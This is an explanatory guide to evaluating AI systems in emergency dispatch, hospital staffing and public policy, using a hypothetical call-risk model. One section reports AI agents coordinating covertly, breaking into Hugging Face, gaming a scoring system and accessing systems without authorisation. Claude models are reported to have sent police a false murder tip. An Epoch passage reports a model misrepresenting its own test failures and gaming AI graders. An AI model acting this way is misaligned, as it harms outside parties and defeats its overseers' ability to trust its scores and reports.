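The saving depends on the 80%, which somebody has to justify with evidence. The method also doesn't work with a vague prior. If the centre were 80% confident that the rate is at most 1% and knew nothing more about it, no amount of failure-free testing would raise its guaranteed confidence, because the worst case would put the whole 80% at exactly 1%, and a test can hardly distinguish that rate from one just above it.

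### Choosing the comparator

A criterion such as "below 1%" doesn't reflect how well people do without the model. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If dispatchers put 3% of critical calls in the lowest group, a model that does so 1% of the time would be an improvement. A centre that insisted on 0.1% might reject the model and keep the 3% error rate.

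The right comparator is what would happen in the same situation if the service did not adopt the proposed use. An easier comparator would make the model look better than it is, as a comparison with chance would have done in the Swedish trial.

| Use | Comparator | Easier comparator to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study of heatwaves | Hospital and death records for the same days | The number of calls alone |
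| Pilot at one dispatch centre | Dispatchers without the estimate, in the same months | Dispatchers in an unusually busy earlier season |
| Staffing advice for a hospital | Planners' forecast from last year's admissions | The same number of staff on every shift |
| Advice to a ministry on ambulance stations | A map based on past emergencies and travel times | Population alone |
| Automatic dispatch | Dispatchers who can see the estimate | Dispatchers without the model |
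| Ranking callers in a surge | Dispatchers' own ranking during a surge | First come, first served |

Comparing the model and the dispatchers on the same calls works best. Suppose that of 200 critical calls, both identify 140, only the model identifies 40, only the dispatchers identify 10, and both miss 10. The model is ahead by 30 calls, or 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 22 points. The centre can therefore be fairly sure after 200 critical calls that the model is better. It would need about twice as many to measure the model's sensitivity to within three points.

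If the model replaced the dispatchers, the patients in the ten calls that only the dispatchers identified would be worse off than before, even though the average had improved. If dispatchers worked with the model and acted on every warning from either source, they could identify up to 190 of the 200.

### When more testing is worth the delay

A centre can always ask for more data. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues argue that when people have to choose now, they should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage is small or not statistically significant. In their example, a statistician has a train to catch, and one bus gets there on time in 70% of cases and another in 67%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the first bus is still the better choice.

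Requiring statistical significance can also make research impossible. In another of their examples, a model tested on 600 patients would spare nine in every 100 an unnecessary biopsy at a threshold of 10%. Showing that its net benefit was significantly higher than that of biopsying everyone would take four or five times as many patients. At a threshold of 7.5% it would take about 12,000, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably be too few. Patients would keep having unnecessary biopsies in the meantime.

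The argument depends on the comparison including everything that matters, and for a dispatch centre it may not. A new system takes staff time, and a visible failure could make dispatchers ignore later alerts. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) accepts that clinicians may want to be sure of a low risk of harm before they give up an established practice. The 2023 paper objects that none of this work includes an example where a confidence interval led to a better decision. Even so, it calls for good statistical evidence that a model predicts the outcome at all, and it supports collecting more data if the results leave a clear possibility of harm.

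More testing is useful only if the result could change the decision, and it is most useful when the system might do either a lot of good or a lot of harm and will affect many people. A hospital that would use the staffing advice whether its error was 5% or 8% has no reason to spend a year finding out which. During a crisis, people may also die because of the delay, and the service has to weigh those deaths against the ones that an untested system might cause.

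A centre can often test without a long delay. It can start with a limited use, such as letting the estimate raise a caller's priority but never lower it, and collect outcomes meanwhile. It can also pool its data with other centres. Ten centres of the same size could collect 2,995 critical calls in about six weeks instead of 15 months, as long as they all used the same version and cut-offs and somebody checked that the model performed similarly in each.

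## Gather evidence in research and pilots

A dispatch centre can start testing the call-risk model on old records, but it must eventually try the model on live calls, where a mistake could affect a patient. Most rules exempt research and development from the requirements for finished systems. These exemptions end roughly when a test begins to affect real people, though the exact point varies by regime.

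### Where the exemptions end

The EU's AI Act contains two research exemptions. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls them the development-phase exemption and the scientific-use exemption. The development-phase exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, even if the developer plans to sell it. The scientific-use exemption covers only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If a university buys a company's cancer-detection system and uses it only for research, the exemption does not apply, because the company did not develop the system solely for that purpose. Nor would it apply to researchers who bought the call-risk model for their heatwave study, although this would matter little because their use is not on the high-risk list.

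The development-phase exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Article 60 allows providers of high-risk systems to do this before the system goes on the market, under conditions that include the following:

- The provider submits a testing plan to the national authority, which must approve it. In countries that allow tacit approval, 30 days without an answer count as a yes.
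- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time.
- Qualified people oversee the test.
- The test lasts at most six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- People can reverse or disregard the system's outputs.
- After a serious incident, the provider reports it and fixes the problem at once, or else suspends or ends the test.

The conditions on consent and reversal are poorly suited to an emergency line. A person with chest pain cannot read an information sheet before describing the pain, and Article 60 makes an exception to consent for law enforcement but not for medical emergencies. A dispatcher can reverse a wrong priority but cannot undo a ten-minute ambulance delay that it caused.

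Meszaros and colleagues argue that running a diagnostic system silently in a hospital, with its output hidden, may count as testing it for its intended purpose, which would require approval, consent and a time limit. Checking only the hardware or the data connection may still count as development. Under the Act's definition, a test subject must "participate" in the test. A supplier could argue that callers in a silent trial do not, but it should ask the authority before relying on that argument.

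*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes the other legal route, the regulatory sandbox, where a provider tests a system in a controlled environment under a plan agreed with the authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires every member state to have access to a working sandbox by 2 August 2027.

The same regulation extended Article 60 to more products, including medical devices, which will help the call-risk model's supplier if the model turns out to be a medical device. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in some other products, such as cars, aircraft and machinery. Article 60a requires an agreed testing plan but omits Article 60's condition that people can reverse the outputs, which a braking system could hardly meet. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on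 AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026.

In Canada, a federal department can explore a system in a test environment without following the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as long as the results do not enter into decisions about real clients. The directive therefore probably would not cover a silent trial, but it applies to a pilot of any size if the outputs contribute to such decisions. The Government of Canada also expects departments to plan for compliance during testing, and to test their safeguards as well as the system.

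The American rules are the most lenient. Memorandum M-25-21 from OMB, the White House's budget office, exempts a pilot from the seven minimum practices on four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and the agency must track that certification centrally. People must be able to opt in and out "when possible", and the agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot. However, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list pilots separately from deployed systems, so outsiders can compare the inventories from year to year to see which pilots never finish.

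### Four stages for the call-risk model

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a paper on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends introducing a system in stages: a silent phase, then a pilot of the workflow, then a study of its impact with a comparator from the same period. Adding a retrospective test at the start gives the call-risk model four stages. In the table, dispatchers set a priority first, and the model's estimate can only raise it. The table's limits are invented, and a real centre should set its own before starting.

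| Stage | What the centre measures | Who is exposed | Acceptance criterion | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test on 19,250 old calls | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration | Nobody's care changes, but private records could leak | The whole confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 85% | The centre cannot trace the outcome of more than 1% of calls |
| Silent trial for two months | The same on live calls, plus delays, downtime and missing data | Nobody sees an estimate, but a fault could slow the dispatch computers | The same sensitivity, and an estimate within ten seconds for 95% of calls | The dispatch software slows down |
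| Supervised pilot on a quarter of shifts for two months | How often dispatchers raise a priority, how often they are right, and how long other patients wait | Callers on those shifts, including patients who lose an ambulance to a false alarm | Dispatchers act on at least 70% of correct flags, and other urgent patients wait no longer | Reviewers link a death to the model, or the average urgent wait rises by a minute |
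| Wider comparison across several centres for a year | How many critical callers get an ambulance in time, and how many die | All callers in the centres that use the model | At least five percentage points more critical callers get an ambulance in time than without the model | An independent committee finds at a planned review that patients are clearly doing worse |

The pilot carries some risk even though the model can never lower a priority, because sending more urgent ambulances would make other patients wait longer. At 10,000 calls a month, the model flags 1,160. Suppose dispatchers have already sent ambulances to 140 of the critical callers among them. If they acted on every other flag, they could send up to 1,020 more urgent ambulances a month, about 50% more than the 2,000 they send now. Using the model on a quarter of shifts limits the increase to about 255.

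The pilot would include only about 100 critical calls, far too few to show whether the model saves lives. It is meant to test whether dispatchers understand the estimates, act on them and cope with the false alarms. It still needs a comparison group, which the other three-quarters of shifts can provide if the centre chooses at random which shifts use the model.

A stopping rule also has to work quickly. Deaths may take days to appear in hospital records, so the centre needs at least one measure it can read the same day, such as waiting times. Somebody on duty must have authority to switch the model off without asking a manager first. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* adds that users should suspend a system when data it requires are missing, or when its performance falls outside limits set in advance.

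### Silent trials in practice

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. The model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, and the researchers later compared them with the actual stays. Hiding them mattered because a doctor who sees a prediction that a child will leave on Thursday may plan for Thursday, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

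The researchers grouped the results by month, which can reveal a gradual decline. But 1,052 admissions over six months is only about 175 a month. If a model is right 80% of the time, chance alone could move its monthly accuracy by about six percentage points in either direction. A hospital might therefore react to noise if it stopped the trial after one bad month, or miss a real decline if it ignored small drops. It would do better to decide beforehand how many bad months in a row should prompt an investigation.

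A silent trial can also provide evidence for the later safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team first ran its AI system with the output hidden from radiologists. Because nothing changed for patients, local governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation, which needs fewer approvals than research. The team used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety case.

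No formal guidance exists for silent trials in health care, and researchers differ in what they call these trials and what they report, according to a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues (cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*). A dispatch centre therefore has to write its own protocol. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* suggests including a check for bias across patient groups and stress tests with difficult inputs. In orthopaedics, those inputs might be scans distorted by a metal implant. For the call-risk model, they might be calls with a bad line, two people talking at once, or a caller who barely speaks the local language.

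The protocol should include an end date too. Suppose the model flags 40 critical callers in a typical month whom dispatchers miss. During a silent trial, nobody acts on those flags. This is defensible while nobody knows whether acting on them would help, but it becomes less so each month after the model has met its criteria. Many projects never reach this stage. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, notes that most of them did not address silent testing or prospective trials.

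### What to record in a live study

Two reporting guidelines help with the last two stages. DECIDE-AI, which Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers small early studies in which clinicians use an AI system on real patients. Its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones include how often users agreed with the system, what errors occurred, how quickly users learned to work with it, and whether anyone modified it during the study. An early study of this kind in Copenhagen might have revealed, before the full trial, that dispatchers often did not act on alerts about cardiac arrests.

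CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items for AI systems to CONSORT, the general checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they tested, how they handled missing or poor data, how the output contributed to decisions, and what they learned from the system's errors. CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 edition of CONSORT, which was updated in 2025, so a trial team should use the 2025 checklist and add the AI items.

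Neither guideline sets a minimum for accuracy or safety, so a team can follow either one fully and still be reporting a weak study. The checklists are most useful before the study starts, because a centre that has not recorded when dispatchers disagreed with the model cannot reconstruct that record a year later.

*Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends assigning whole wards or hospitals at random to work with or without a model, and says that such evidence is still scarce. In a dispatch trial that shows alerts for a random half of calls, dispatchers may learn from those alerts and handle the other calls differently, which would hide part of the model's effect. Randomising by dispatch centre reduces this risk, but with only a few centres, researchers can easily mistake a difference between the centres for an effect of the model.

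### What the NHS learned from 13 evaluations

Between 2020 and 2024, the AI in Health and Care Award gave more than £100 million to technologies for the health service in England. Independent teams evaluated 13 of them in everyday use, and NHS England collected the lessons in *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations*. Only four of the 13 teams had interim results at the time of the main review in early 2023, so the lessons are more about how to run such studies than about whether the products worked.

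Only two of the evaluations were designed as randomised trials. The others compared results before and after the product arrived, which made the results hard to interpret for a product that helped doctors choose stroke treatments. At the interim report, more patients were having clots removed mechanically, but the evaluators could not tell whether the product was responsible or the procedure was becoming more common across the country. They had planned to compare some of their 34 sites with similar sites that did not have the product. The product also let specialists view scans remotely, so faster image sharing might have helped more than the AI did. The evaluators interviewed clinicians to separate the two effects.

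NHS England recommends that future programmes encourage non-randomised designs combined with interviews. These designs let suppliers update their products during the study and are easier to adapt when a hospital drops out. However, if a product is updated halfway through, the results come from two different systems. Where an error can kill, a dispatch centre should keep the same version throughout the study and randomise if it can. Switching the call-risk model on for randomly chosen shifts and off for the others costs very little, which is seldom true of a new scanner.

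Low use undermined another evaluation. A team had planned to study a tool for chest images at eight sites, four with the tool and four without. It recruited only two sites, which sent fewer images than expected, and their clinicians were not using the output in patient care. The team switched to comparing the tool's output with past clinical assessments, and planned to ask 60 clinicians what they would do if they disagreed with the tool. Answers to a hypothetical question are much weaker evidence than decisions about real patients. NHS England recommends checking use and data quality at least every quarter, but in a two-month pilot somebody should check every week.

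Several other lessons apply directly to a dispatch centre:

- **Appoint the evaluators early.** The NHS evaluators started after the awards process had selected the projects and suppliers had settled their plans, which sometimes ruled out randomisation.
- **Check the supplier's figures.** Some evaluators found a different accuracy from the one the company had reported.
- **Get written confirmation of the study's legal status.** Some teams classed their work as service evaluation, but the people who controlled the data refused access without proof of research approval.
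- **Allow at least two years for a study at several sites.** Planning, measuring current practice and letting staff get used to the product each take several months.

The two years are hard to fit within Article 60's limit of six months, or twelve with an extension. A supplier could do the planning and baseline work before that period starts, but a year-long comparison across several centres would leave almost no margin. The supplier may have to put the model through the full conformity assessment first and run the comparison afterwards.

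Evaluators should not judge a pilot's success by user satisfaction. NHS England's summary lists patient satisfaction among the measures evaluators used for safety, yet patients may not know that an AI system was involved. A caller may be grateful for an ambulance that came in 12 minutes without knowing that it could have come in seven. Staff opinions can mislead too. One interim report suggested that an AI tool would probably make junior radiologists more confident, but confidence helps patients only if those radiologists are also right more often. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because dispatchers who dislike a tool may stop using it.

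### Conditional use and pilots that never end

NICE's early value assessments offer a middle way between a pilot and full adoption. NICE reviews a promising product that has limited evidence and may recommend using it for a time while the supplier and hospitals collect the missing evidence. In January 2025, for example, it recommended four AI products on these terms to help urgent care staff find broken bones on X-rays. A health professional still looks at every image, and the software can point out fractures they might have missed.

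NICE sometimes requires more research before it allows conditional use. In 2023 it did so for AI used on chest X-rays when family doctors refer patients with possible lung cancer. The call-risk model might qualify for conditional use in the supervised pilot, where dispatchers set their own priority first. It would be much less likely to qualify for ranking callers in a surge, because dispatchers have less than a minute to notice a mistake.

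Conditional use and pilots both risk becoming permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Staff get used to the tool and lose practice at working without it. The comparator can also disappear once every centre has switched the tool on. This happened with some products in the NHS award, which hospitals had installed before the evaluations began, making randomisation impossible.

A centre can guard against this by setting an end date on which the software switches off unless a named manager approves further use. The manager should have to record whether the model met each criterion. One extension is reasonable if, for example, a mild winter produced too few calls, but a second usually means that the study was too small or that people are avoiding the result.

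### When the experiment itself does harm

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, can do harm before anybody uses their output, so the reason for exempting research does not hold for them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating with each other, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

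The incident also made the evidence less reliable. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents had tried to get an automated scoring system to accept answers they had reached by cheating, so OpenAI could not assume their scores were accurate. The METR team then had so many records to examine that it relied heavily on one of the models that had cooperated in the attack to analyze them. The team noticed no lies in that model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any. OpenAI has since slowed some of its research and tightened its security and monitoring.

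In July, Anthropic, another AI company, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In October it disclosed further cases on real websites, some run by government agencies. During one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic described the impact of the October cases as minimal.

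The delay in noticing the false tip is more worrying than the tip's effect. The model sent it on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, and the police heard about it nine days after that, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic then ended the test. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. That is a good rule for restarting an experiment because it depends on evidence rather than a date. The US government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

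A simple version of the call-risk model could not do anything like this, but one built on an agent might. Even the simple version could cause harm in a silent trial if it overloaded the computers that dispatchers rely on, so the risk depends more on what a system can access than on whether its users call the work research.

Researchers therefore need one set of evidence to publish a finding and another to run the experiment safely. For the heatwave study, the two might look like this:

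| | To publish the finding | To run the experiment safely |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Severe emergencies rise during heatwaves | The study cannot affect callers or expose their records |
| Evidence | The model makes the same kinds of error on hot and cool days, and hospital and death records show the same rise | The model runs on a secure copy of the records, with no connection to the internet or the dispatch software |
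| When researchers need it | Before publication | Before the first run, with monitoring until the last |
| Who checks it | Other researchers | An ethics committee, and a person who can stop the study |
| If it is wrong | Researchers can correct the paper | The harm may already have happened |

Evidence that a model predicts well does not show that it is unable to act on its predictions. The call-risk model could have a sensitivity of 95% and still be able to send an ambulance during a silent trial. Before the first live call, a technician can try to dispatch an ambulance from the model's own account and confirm that the software blocks the attempt.

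## Test a system that advises an institution

When a hospital uses the call-risk model for staffing advice, two planners read the estimates, compare them with last year's admissions and write a roster. The hospital has to test the planners and the model together, because the planners may ignore a good estimate or correct a bad one.

### Deciding the same cases in three ways

The study needs decisions on the same cases from people alone, from the system alone, and from people using the system. In a study of hospital staffing, each case can be a past shift. The planners receive only the information available a week before the shift and decide whether to add nurses to the normal roster. An analyst converts the system's forecast into a decision using a fixed rule, such as adding nurses whenever the forecast is for more critically ill patients than the normal roster can handle. Hospital records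 then show whether the shift needed the extra nurses.

No planner should decide the same shift both with and without the model, because they may remember it. One group can decide the first hundred shifts alone and the next hundred with the model, while another group uses the model only for the first hundred. Two planners are too few for this, so the hospital would have to borrow some from elsewhere. The hospital should also show planners the model's estimates at the same point as in real work, because they may stick to a number they have already written down or start from the model's number if they see it first.

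Some cases must be ones where the system is wrong. Real mistakes from a silent trial are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Suppose the planners and the model make the following numbers of correct decisions about 200 shifts:

| Model's advice | Shifts | Planners alone | Model alone | Planners with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 116 | 160 | 148 |
| Adds nurses when the shift doesn't need them | 16 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
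| Misses a busy shift | 24 | 16 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 144 | 160 | 162 |

Planners get more shifts right overall with the model (162) than without it (144). But on the 40 shifts where the model's advice is wrong, they get only 14 right with it, compared with 28 on their own. A study that reported only totals would not show this harm.

### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion or to miss what it does not flag. A planner makes an error of commission by adding unneeded nurses because the model recommended them, and an error of omission by keeping the normal roster before a busy shift because the model gave no warning.

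Planners also make mistakes without any help, so the study has to subtract those:

automation bias = error rate with the system − error rate without it, on cases where the system is wrong

When the model recommends unneeded nurses, planners make the wrong decision on 8 of 16 shifts with it and 4 of 16 without it, a difference of 25 percentage points. When it misses a busy shift, they make the wrong decision on 18 of 24 with it and 8 of 24 without it, a difference of 42 points. Telling planners to double-check the model's recommendations would do little about missed busy shifts, because there is no recommendation to check. They would also need a routine for when the model makes no recommendation, such as looking up holidays and large public events every week.

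Sixteen shifts are too few for a precise answer, since the margin of error around 8 out of 16 is about 25 percentage points either way. Using more shifts and keeping the real proportion of mistakes is safer than deliberately including more of the model's mistakes. If the model were wrong half the time, planners would soon learn to distrust it, and the study would underestimate their bias in normal work. An analyst who does include more mistakes must weight the results back to the real proportion, here 0.8 × 92.5% + 0.2 × 35% = 81%.

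Counting how often planners override the model helps measure its influence but doesn't show whether the overrides were wise. Planners who reject one recommendation in ten may be catching the model's mistakes or discarding good advice.

### What experiments on people and AI found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most likely to succeed when people alone outperformed AI alone, and in tasks that involved creating content.

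A likely reason is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when it has made a mistake, so many of their corrections do harm. This is a concern for staffing, which involves making decisions rather than creating content. Still, people and AI together can do better than people alone, even when they do worse than the AI alone. A hospital that now relies on planners would gain from such a combination, though it should find out why the planners override the model at the wrong times.

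Those experiments are out of date because they predate today's systems. Two Swedish trials published in 2026 compared people with and without AI in working services, and both favoured people with AI. One was the dispatch trial in which only one ambulance was available, and the other was a much larger trial of breast cancer screening.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this process or to one with AI. According to Lund University, the AI's risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images, and the AI marked suspicious findings for them.

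Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. In interim results, AI had also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% fall that was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise). The result still met the trial's acceptance criterion, which was only that AI should not raise the rate by more than 20%. That criterion is sensible for a service that wants to save radiologists' time without harming patients, but it would not be enough for one that wanted to advertise fewer missed cancers.

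The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 women were screened with AI and 52,872 without. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 and 93 women, respectively, had interval cancers, which appear between screenings. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that a later screening would have caught, or that would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how much the women benefited from finding them early.

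The trial tested a whole process, so it cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. It also had no group that relied on AI alone. These limits matter little to a service choosing between the same two processes, but a service that wanted to keep two radiologists for every mammogram and add only the marks would need other evidence.

### Written analysis and Epoch AI's test on its own work

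Advisers may also want written analysis, such as a memo on why winter shifts run short of nurses. A memo's quality can't be checked against hospital records, so it has to be graded. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, built an automated grader for 40 complete projects, each with a rubric listing what good work must contain. Most recent models did well on structured tasks but differed considerably on tasks that needed judgement.

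*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch graded the results by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the real tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. An institution that chose between Fable and Astra by the index would have seen no reason to prefer either.

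In an earlier round in October, Epoch gave each model 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models received about the same context as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The two leading models in that round also averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that such a score still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. The points a model earns may also be the easy ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the conclusion would have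 had no reason to doubt that finding.

An institution can copy most of this method:

- **Choose real tasks that come up regularly.** The system should get the files, tools and background that a new colleague would get.
- **Write the rubric before seeing any answers.** It should reflect the standard for staff, and it should identify mistakes that sink a piece of work however good the rest is.
- **Have people grade the work without knowing who or what produced it.** Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.
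- **Approve one task at a time, and repeat the test when the model changes.** Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. The group now partly automates that step.

If its advisers will edit the system's drafts, the institution should leave the ban on human help out of its test. It should grade the edited memo, compare it with one that an adviser wrote alone, and record how long each took. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, has tested AI agents working with people on 322 jobs that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* explains that expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and sorted them into critical, important, optional and pitfall. The article treats what it took to get the agents to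 finish a job as more informative than the number of jobs they finished. If an adviser spends three hours repairing a memo that would take two hours to write from scratch, the system has added an hour of work.

Eleven tasks are also too few to show how often a rare but serious error occurs. An institution that relies on such memos for expensive decisions should keep grading a random sample of them after approval.

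### How American banks check their models

Banks have long relied on models to forecast, for example, how many borrowers will fail to repay. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors issued in April 2026, sets out how to check these models. It replaced guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7.

The supervisors want banks to have "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. These experts don't have to work in a separate department, because the supervisors care more about how rigorous the review is than about where the reviewers work. For the staffing advice, a statistician from another part of the hospital could do the job, as long as the director of nursing would listen to a recommendation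 to stop.

Banks should also carry out "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what then happened. If the gap keeps exceeding a limit the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Each month, the hospital can likewise compare the forecast and actual numbers of critically ill patients. It can do this even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The supervisors expect banks to check purchased models too.

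The effort should match the model's "materiality", which depends on its purpose and on how much of the business its output affects. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. Materiality takes account of scale, unlike ratings of influence and consequence, so the staffing advice would deserve a more rigorous review if 40 hospitals used it instead of one. Also using the forecasts to cut permanent nursing posts would extend the model beyond its original purpose, and the supervisors advise considering additional analysis in such cases.

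They also tell banks to look at risk across all their models. A hospital might use the call-risk model for nurse rosters, bed planning and operating schedules. One bad forecast could leave a ward short of nurses and beds on the same day, even if each use had looked harmless in its own review.

The guidance is not enforceable, and the supervisors expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It also excludes AI agents and generative AI, including the language models that write memos, and leaves the controls for these to each bank's own risk management. Its principles suit the simple version of the call-risk model well, but a hospital would need to add something like Epoch's test for written analysis.

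### Better rosters, not better scores

A more accurate forecast does not always produce a better roster. Suppose a ward needs one nurse for every two critically ill patients. If the model forecasts seven patients and eight arrive, the planners schedule four nurses, which is enough. If it forecasts eight patients and nine arrive, they schedule four nurses when the ward needs five. Both forecasts are off by one patient, but only the second leaves the ward understaffed.

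Planners also need to know how uncertain a forecast is. Let S be the cost of lacking nursing capacity for one patient, and U the cost of paying for capacity that nobody needs. Making room for one more patient is worthwhile if

P(more patients arrive than the roster covers) > U ÷ (S + U)

This has the same form as the rule for sending an ambulance. If a shortage is three times as bad as a surplus, the roster should be large enough to keep the chance of a shortage below 25%. Suppose an average of seven critically ill patients arrive each day and the number varies only by chance. A roster for seven would be too small on 40% of days, a roster for eight on 27%, and a roster for nine on 17%, so the planners should cover nine. A model that gave them the correct average but not the spread could lead them to cover seven.

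The hospital can test much of this on past records. Patient arrivals depend very little on how many nurses are working, so an analyst can take the rosters that planners wrote with and without the model for the same past shifts and count the shifts that would have been short of nurses under each roster.

A live test must follow, since extra nurses may be unavailable or managers may refuse to pay for them. The hospital can randomly choose which weeks' rosters the planners write with the model. If 20% of shifts are now short-staffed, the test would need about 900 shifts with the model and 900 without for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. At 21 shifts a week, one hospital would need about 20 months, while ten similar hospitals could finish in about two. Shifts in the same week tend to resemble each other, so the test would take somewhat longer.

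The acceptance criterion might then be that planners using the model leave at least a quarter fewer shifts understaffed than planners using last year's admissions, without scheduling more nurse-hours in total. A higher c-statistic or a smaller forecast error would not count towards it. If forecasts improve but rosters do not, the hospital should look for the reason before asking the supplier for a more accurate model. For example, staff contracts may fix rosters six weeks ahead, while the model forecasts only the next seven days.

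## Test a system whose analysis informs public policy

A hospital learns within days whether a roster was too small. A ministry that decides where to put ambulance stations cannot check its decision that quickly, because stations take years to build and each one affects everybody who lives nearby. The ministry also seldom has a comparison group, because a country has only one network of stations and nobody can observe what would have happened with another.

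Arguments about a policy can go on long after the decision. The official inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 used a model's estimate to state that a lockdown one week earlier could have saved 23,000 lives. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, object that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact.

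A policy can also change the pattern a model learned. If a new ambulance station shortens response times, some patients who would have needed intensive care will recover at home, and a model trained on older calls will overestimate the risk in that area.

### What can replace a direct test

Five kinds of evidence can partly make up for the missing trial:

| Evidence | What analysts do | What it can miss |
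|---|---|---|
| Check on past events | Give the model only data from before a known event, then compare its forecast with what happened | The new policy may differ from anything in the past |
| Sensitivity analysis | Vary the uncertain inputs and see whether the recommendation changes | Anything the model leaves out |
| Independent reproduction | Have another team run the code or rebuild the model | Wrong assumptions that both teams share |
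| Comparison of several models | Put the same question to groups with different methods | Errors in data that all the groups use |
| Scored forecasts | Write down probabilities in advance and score them later | What another policy would have achieved |

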